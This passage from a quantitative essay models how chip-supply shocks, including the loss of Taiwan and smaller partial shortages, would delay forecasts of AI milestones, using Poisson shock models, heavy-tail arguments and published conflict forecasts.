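| Simultaneous | 0.6 | 0.15 years | 0.09 years | 0 | Near zero | Near zero |

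The independent and successive cases both have an expected three partial shocks in five years. When the shocks come in runs of five, a delay of more than a year is almost four times as likely as when they are independent, and nearly as likely as in the Taiwan case. A run of partial shocks differs clearly from the loss of Taiwan only in the probability of a delay of more than two years.

*Common Poisson Shock Models* (Lindskog and McNeil, 2003) illustrates the same problem for insurers with storm losses in France and Germany that average 11 a year in total. If no storm can cause losses in both countries, the number of losses over five years has a mean and variance of 55. If some storms can, the mean stays at 55 but the variance rises to 85, or to 95 if losses in the two countries coincide as often as possible.

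An insurer pays every claim, even if one storm causes several, so the insurance formula adds the losses together. Simultaneous shortages of different chip inputs overlap, so a modeller who used that formula unchanged would overstate the damage from a crisis that hits every input at once.

### Overlapping shocks

The calculation for the independent case adds up every delay, even when two shocks overlap by chance. If each shock lasts six months, about a quarter of them begin during another. Counting the overlapping months once, as the weakest-link rule requires when the shocks hit different inputs, lowers the mean delay from 0.45 to about 0.39 years.

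Overlap matters more in the successive case. Five successive six-month shocks last two and a half years, so two crises within the five years would have a 75% chance of overlapping. If they hit different inputs, the chance of a delay of more than a year falls from 12.2% to about 9%. These corrected figures are still somewhat high, because they include the full delay from a crisis that begins just before the milestone would have arrived.

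### Adding the baseline's own uncertainty

If a timeline model's baseline uncertainty about the arrival date is independent of the shocks, the variance of the delay adds to the baseline variance. The variance of the delay is the expected number of events times the square of the delay from each, which is 0.15 × 3² = 1.35 in the Taiwan case and 3 × 0.15² = 0.0675 in the independent case. A baseline standard deviation of three years therefore rises to √(9 + 1.35) = 3.22 years with the loss of Taiwan and √(9 + 0.0675) = 3.01 years with independent shocks.

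The next table shows how much later the median and the late percentiles fall when the baseline dates follow a normal distribution.

| Case | Standard deviation | Median later by | 90th percentile later by | 99th percentile later by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 3.22 years | 0.39 years | 0.74 years | 1.30 years |
| Independent | 3.01 years | 0.45 years | 0.46 years | 0.48 years |
| Successive | 3.06 years | 0.45 years | 0.52 years | 0.60 years |
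| Simultaneous | 3.00 years | 0.09 years | 0.09 years | 0.10 years |

The median delay in the Taiwan case is zero, but the median arrival date is almost five months later. This happens because some runs that would have reached the milestone shortly before the old median date reach it after that date when Taiwan is lost. The medians in the Taiwan and independent cases differ by about three weeks, while the 99th percentiles differ by ten months.

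The difference between the models shrinks when the baseline is much wider. If arrival dates are spread so widely that moving some of them by three years hardly changes their density, every percentile moves by about the mean delay, which is 0.45 years in both models. Lifland's tail is so long that an occasional three-year delay would change it little, so the choice of model would matter there only if the loss of Taiwan could delay arrival by decades.

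The fixed five-year window also ignores the fact that runs with a later milestone have more time for shocks to occur. If the modeller instead draws shocks until each run's baseline date, and those dates average five years with a standard deviation of three, the final standard deviation is 3.28 years with independent shocks and 3.47 in the Taiwan model. Most of the increase from three years comes from the longer exposure of late runs, which a simulation can include with no extra work.

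### An earlier milestone

Shortening the window to two years reduces the mean delay to 0.18 years in both the Taiwan and independent cases. The chance of losing Taiwan falls from 13.9% to 5.8%. With independent shocks, the median run still has one shock and a delay of eight weeks, but the chance of a delay of more than a year drops to 0.03%. For a forecaster whose median is two years away, as Kokotajlo's was in early 2026, partial shocks therefore typically add weeks, while losing Taiwan is unlikely but would change the forecast greatly.

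A constant rate may overstate the risk to such early milestones. American officials consider a Chinese invasion before 2028 unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They cite delays in China's military preparations and its hopes for Taiwan's 2028 election. They think China may consider force after the election if the pro-independence party wins again.

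Suppose the annual rate of losing Taiwan is 0.01 for the first two years and 0.043 for the next three. The five-year chance of losing Taiwan stays at about 14%, but the two-year chance falls from 5.8% to 2%. The average rate is therefore enough for a five-year forecast, but a forecast for 2028 also depends on how the rate changes over those years.

### Why the largest event sets the far tail

A real loss of Taiwan could last much more or much less than three years. To represent that, a modeller could draw the delay from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding *x* years is (1.5/*x*)² for any *x* above 1.5. The mean is still three years. Half of the delays are shorter than 2.1 years, but 2.25% are longer than ten.

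This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman illustrates the consequence with a poll of 50 students. If their total height is unusually large, many of them are probably a little taller than average. If they have 1,025,000 Instagram followers in total, one student is probably a celebrity with about a million. Wierman calls the first pattern the conspiracy principle and the second the catastrophe principle.

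The independent case follows the conspiracy principle, since it takes seven ordinary shocks to lose more than a year. With Pareto delays, the Taiwan case follows the catastrophe principle. For many heavy-tailed distributions, including the Pareto, the chance that a sum of *n* independent draws exceeds a very high threshold *t* is approximately

P(*X*₁ + … + *X*ₙ > *t*) ≈ *n* × P(*X*₁ > *t*)

This is the principle of the single big jump. It says that the sum becomes extreme almost only when one of its terms does.

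For a ten-year delay, the formula multiplies the expected number of losses of Taiwan (0.15) by the 2.25% chance that a given loss causes a delay of more than ten years, which gives 0.34%. The full calculation gives 0.38%, because two shorter delays can occasionally add up to ten years. Adding all the shocks from the independent case raises the result only to 0.42%. Those shocks alone would have to strike 67 times in five years to cause a ten-year delay.

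*The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) uses computer experiments to compare sums of heavy-tailed draws with the largest draw in each sum. It finds that the approximation works fairly close to the peak of the distribution as well as at its far end.

The result also holds if a war sets off the partial shocks. Foss and Richards (2008) point out in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* that adding a variable with a sufficiently light tail leaves the far tail of a heavy-tailed one unchanged, however strongly the two depend on each other. Let *X* be the delay from losing Taiwan and *Y* the total delay from partial shocks. *Y*'s tail is light enough if *Y* is far less likely to reach even a moderate size than *X* is to exceed a long delay *x*. "Moderate" here means an amount that grows with *x* but is small enough that adding it to *X* barely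 changes the chance of exceeding *x*. A modeller who cares only about delays of decades can therefore leave out the partial shocks without working out how they relate to the war.

That doesn't hold for delays of a year or two. With the original fixed delays, adding the independent shocks to the Taiwan case doubles the mean delay to 0.90 years and raises the median from zero to 0.45 years. The chance of a delay longer than a year rises from 13.9% to 16.8%.

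The principle can also fail when two heavy-tailed delays share a cause. In Foss and Richards's extreme example, the two variables are always equal, so one is never large without the other. A war over Taiwan that spread to South Korea might come close to this by causing long outages in both packaging and memory. A modeller can handle this case by entering the wider war as one event with its own, longer delay.

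### Whether past trends already contain the small shocks

One objection to the portfolio model is that compute trends come from a period that already had shortages. Whitfill and colleagues fit constant growth rates to 2019–2025, which includes the pandemic, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes logic, packaging and HBM as in tight supply since 2023. If these disruptions slowed the growth that forecasters now extrapolate, adding partial shocks to the forecast would count their effect twice.

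The error could be as large as the entire delay the portfolio model predicts. If there are 0.6 shocks a year and each delays progress by 0.15 years, the delay grows by 0.09 years per year, so compute would have grown at 91% of its undisturbed rate. A forecast that extends the measured trend would already include 0.45 years of delay over five years, and adding the shocks again would double that to 0.90.

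The remedy is to estimate what growth would have been without the shocks. If compute grew fourfold a year while running at 91% of its undisturbed rate, it would have grown 4^(1/0.91), or about 4.6-fold, without them. A modeller who starts from 4.6 and then draws the shocks gets the same mean arrival date as from extending the trend, and the standard deviation rises only from 3.00 to 3.01 years. If the objection were fully right, independent partial shocks would hardly be worth modelling.

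That argument is only partly right, because the trend accounts for past shocks only if they slowed growth. Companies and governments have reported no loss of AI chips from the interruptions since January 2024, and the packaging shortage came from rising demand. This suggests that supply shocks did little to slow recent growth. Their effect during the pandemic years is less clear.

There will be less slack to absorb the next shocks, especially in logic, because AI chips now use a much larger share of advanced wafers than in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, which suggests a growing dependence on memory too. This evidence is weaker because newer chips carry more memory, so its share would have risen even with plenty of supply.

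The modeller should add only the part of the delay from future shocks that the trend does not already include. Suppose past and future shocks come at the same rate, but past ones caused delays of 0.05 years each and future ones will cause delays of 0.15. The trend already includes the first 0.05 years, so the modeller should add 0.10 years per shock, or 0.30 years over five years instead of 0.45. The trend may already include more of the delay for HBM and packaging, which had little slack even in 2025, than for logic.

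The loss of Taiwan doesn't raise this problem. It didn't happen during the period used to measure the trend, so none of its three-year delay is in the data.

### How much depends on the rate for Taiwan

Forecasts of a conflict differ several-fold, even when made in the same month. In November 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) showed a consensus of 1% for an invasion, blockade or attack on Taiwan's main island within six months, or about 2% a year. On Metaculus, casens's 2022 question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* gave a 10% chance of an invasion by 2028, or about 5% a year. A related question on a full-scale blockade, with only 90 forecasters, gave 40% by 2030 and 70% by 2035, or 12% to 13% a year.

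The table applies these rates to the Taiwan case, keeping the three-year delay and the five-year window.

| Rate per year | Basis | Chance of a loss | Mean delay | Standard deviation with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Illustrative low value | 4.9% | 0.15 years | 3.07 years |
| 0.02 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, any attack | 9.5% | 0.30 years | 3.15 years |
| 0.03 | Main calculation | 13.9% | 0.45 years | 3.22 years |
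| 0.05 | Metaculus, invasion | 22.1% | 0.75 years | 3.35 years |
| 0.12 | Metaculus, blockade | 45.1% | 1.80 years | 3.79 years |

The median delay is zero in every row and would stay zero until the rate of losing Taiwan reached about 0.14 a year. The Taiwan case also has a greater chance of a delay of more than a year than the independent case, unless its rate falls below 0.007 a year, a third of the RAND figure. The comparison of means is fragile because it was an assumption to begin with. At a rate of 0.02, independent shocks cause the longer mean delay, and at 0.05 the loss of Taiwan does.

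The bottom row probably overstates the delay, because a blockade could end with the factories intact. If each blockade stopped the growth of compute for six months, a rate of 0.12 would give a mean delay of 0.30 years, less than in the main calculation. An analyst quoted in Business Today's *US China conflict over Taiwan* thinks China may be preparing for a customs quarantine or a blockade rather than an invasion, and says no one has a good idea how to price the risk of war.

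The length of the delay is even less certain than the rate. At a rate of 0.03 a year, a 20-month delay gives a mean of 0.25 years and a 15-year delay gives 2.25. Better estimates of the chance of war would not narrow that ninefold range.

### A combined model

Lindskog and McNeil's framework can include both the loss of Taiwan and a portfolio of partial shocks, because it starts with a list of event types. Each type has its own rate, a chance of hitting each input, and a distribution of losses that can be correlated across the inputs it hits. The loss of Taiwan is the most severe joint event on the list and always removes both logic and packaging. An earthquake in Taiwan might hit the same two inputs for a few days, and a fire at a memory plant would hit only HBM.

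Lindskog and McNeil suggest that in practice one distribution of loss sizes may be enough for all event types, as is common in insurance. That would be a mistake here, because a helium shortage and an invasion differ in length by years.

In each run, the simulation would:

1. draw a baseline path for compute and AI progress;
2. draw events of each type, along with the size and duration of the loss to every input they hit;
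3. add up the losses within each input month by month, and subtract stocks and slack;
4. let the scarcest input set AI chip output for the month, with some substitution in long shortages;
5. feed the lost chips into the path for AI progress, and continue until the milestone arrives.

A simplified version with fixed delays shows what each part contributes. In this version, the loss of Taiwan occurs at a rate of 0.03 a year and causes a delay of three years. Crises with successive shocks occur at 0.04 a year and cause a delay of 0.75 years each, and isolated partial shocks occur at 0.4 a year and cause a delay of 0.15 years each. These numbers are also illustrative, and the window is again five years.

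| Events included | Mean delay | Median delay | Chance of over 1 year | Chance of over 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three types | 0.90 years | 0.45 years | 24.1% | 14.2% |
| Taiwan only | 0.45 years | 0 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Crises and isolated shocks only | 0.45 years | 0.30 years | 11.8% | 0.4% |

The loss of Taiwan accounts for half of the mean delay and 90% of the variance in delay. Leaving out the partial shocks would cut the chance of a delay longer than one year by over 40%, but would hardly change the chance of one longer than two years. That chance would almost disappear if the loss of Taiwan were left out instead.

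A forecaster can publish the results with and without each type of event from the same set of runs. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* asks for explicit estimates, and this would provide them. It would also let a reader who disagrees with the 3% for Taiwan substitute another number and see how the forecast changes.
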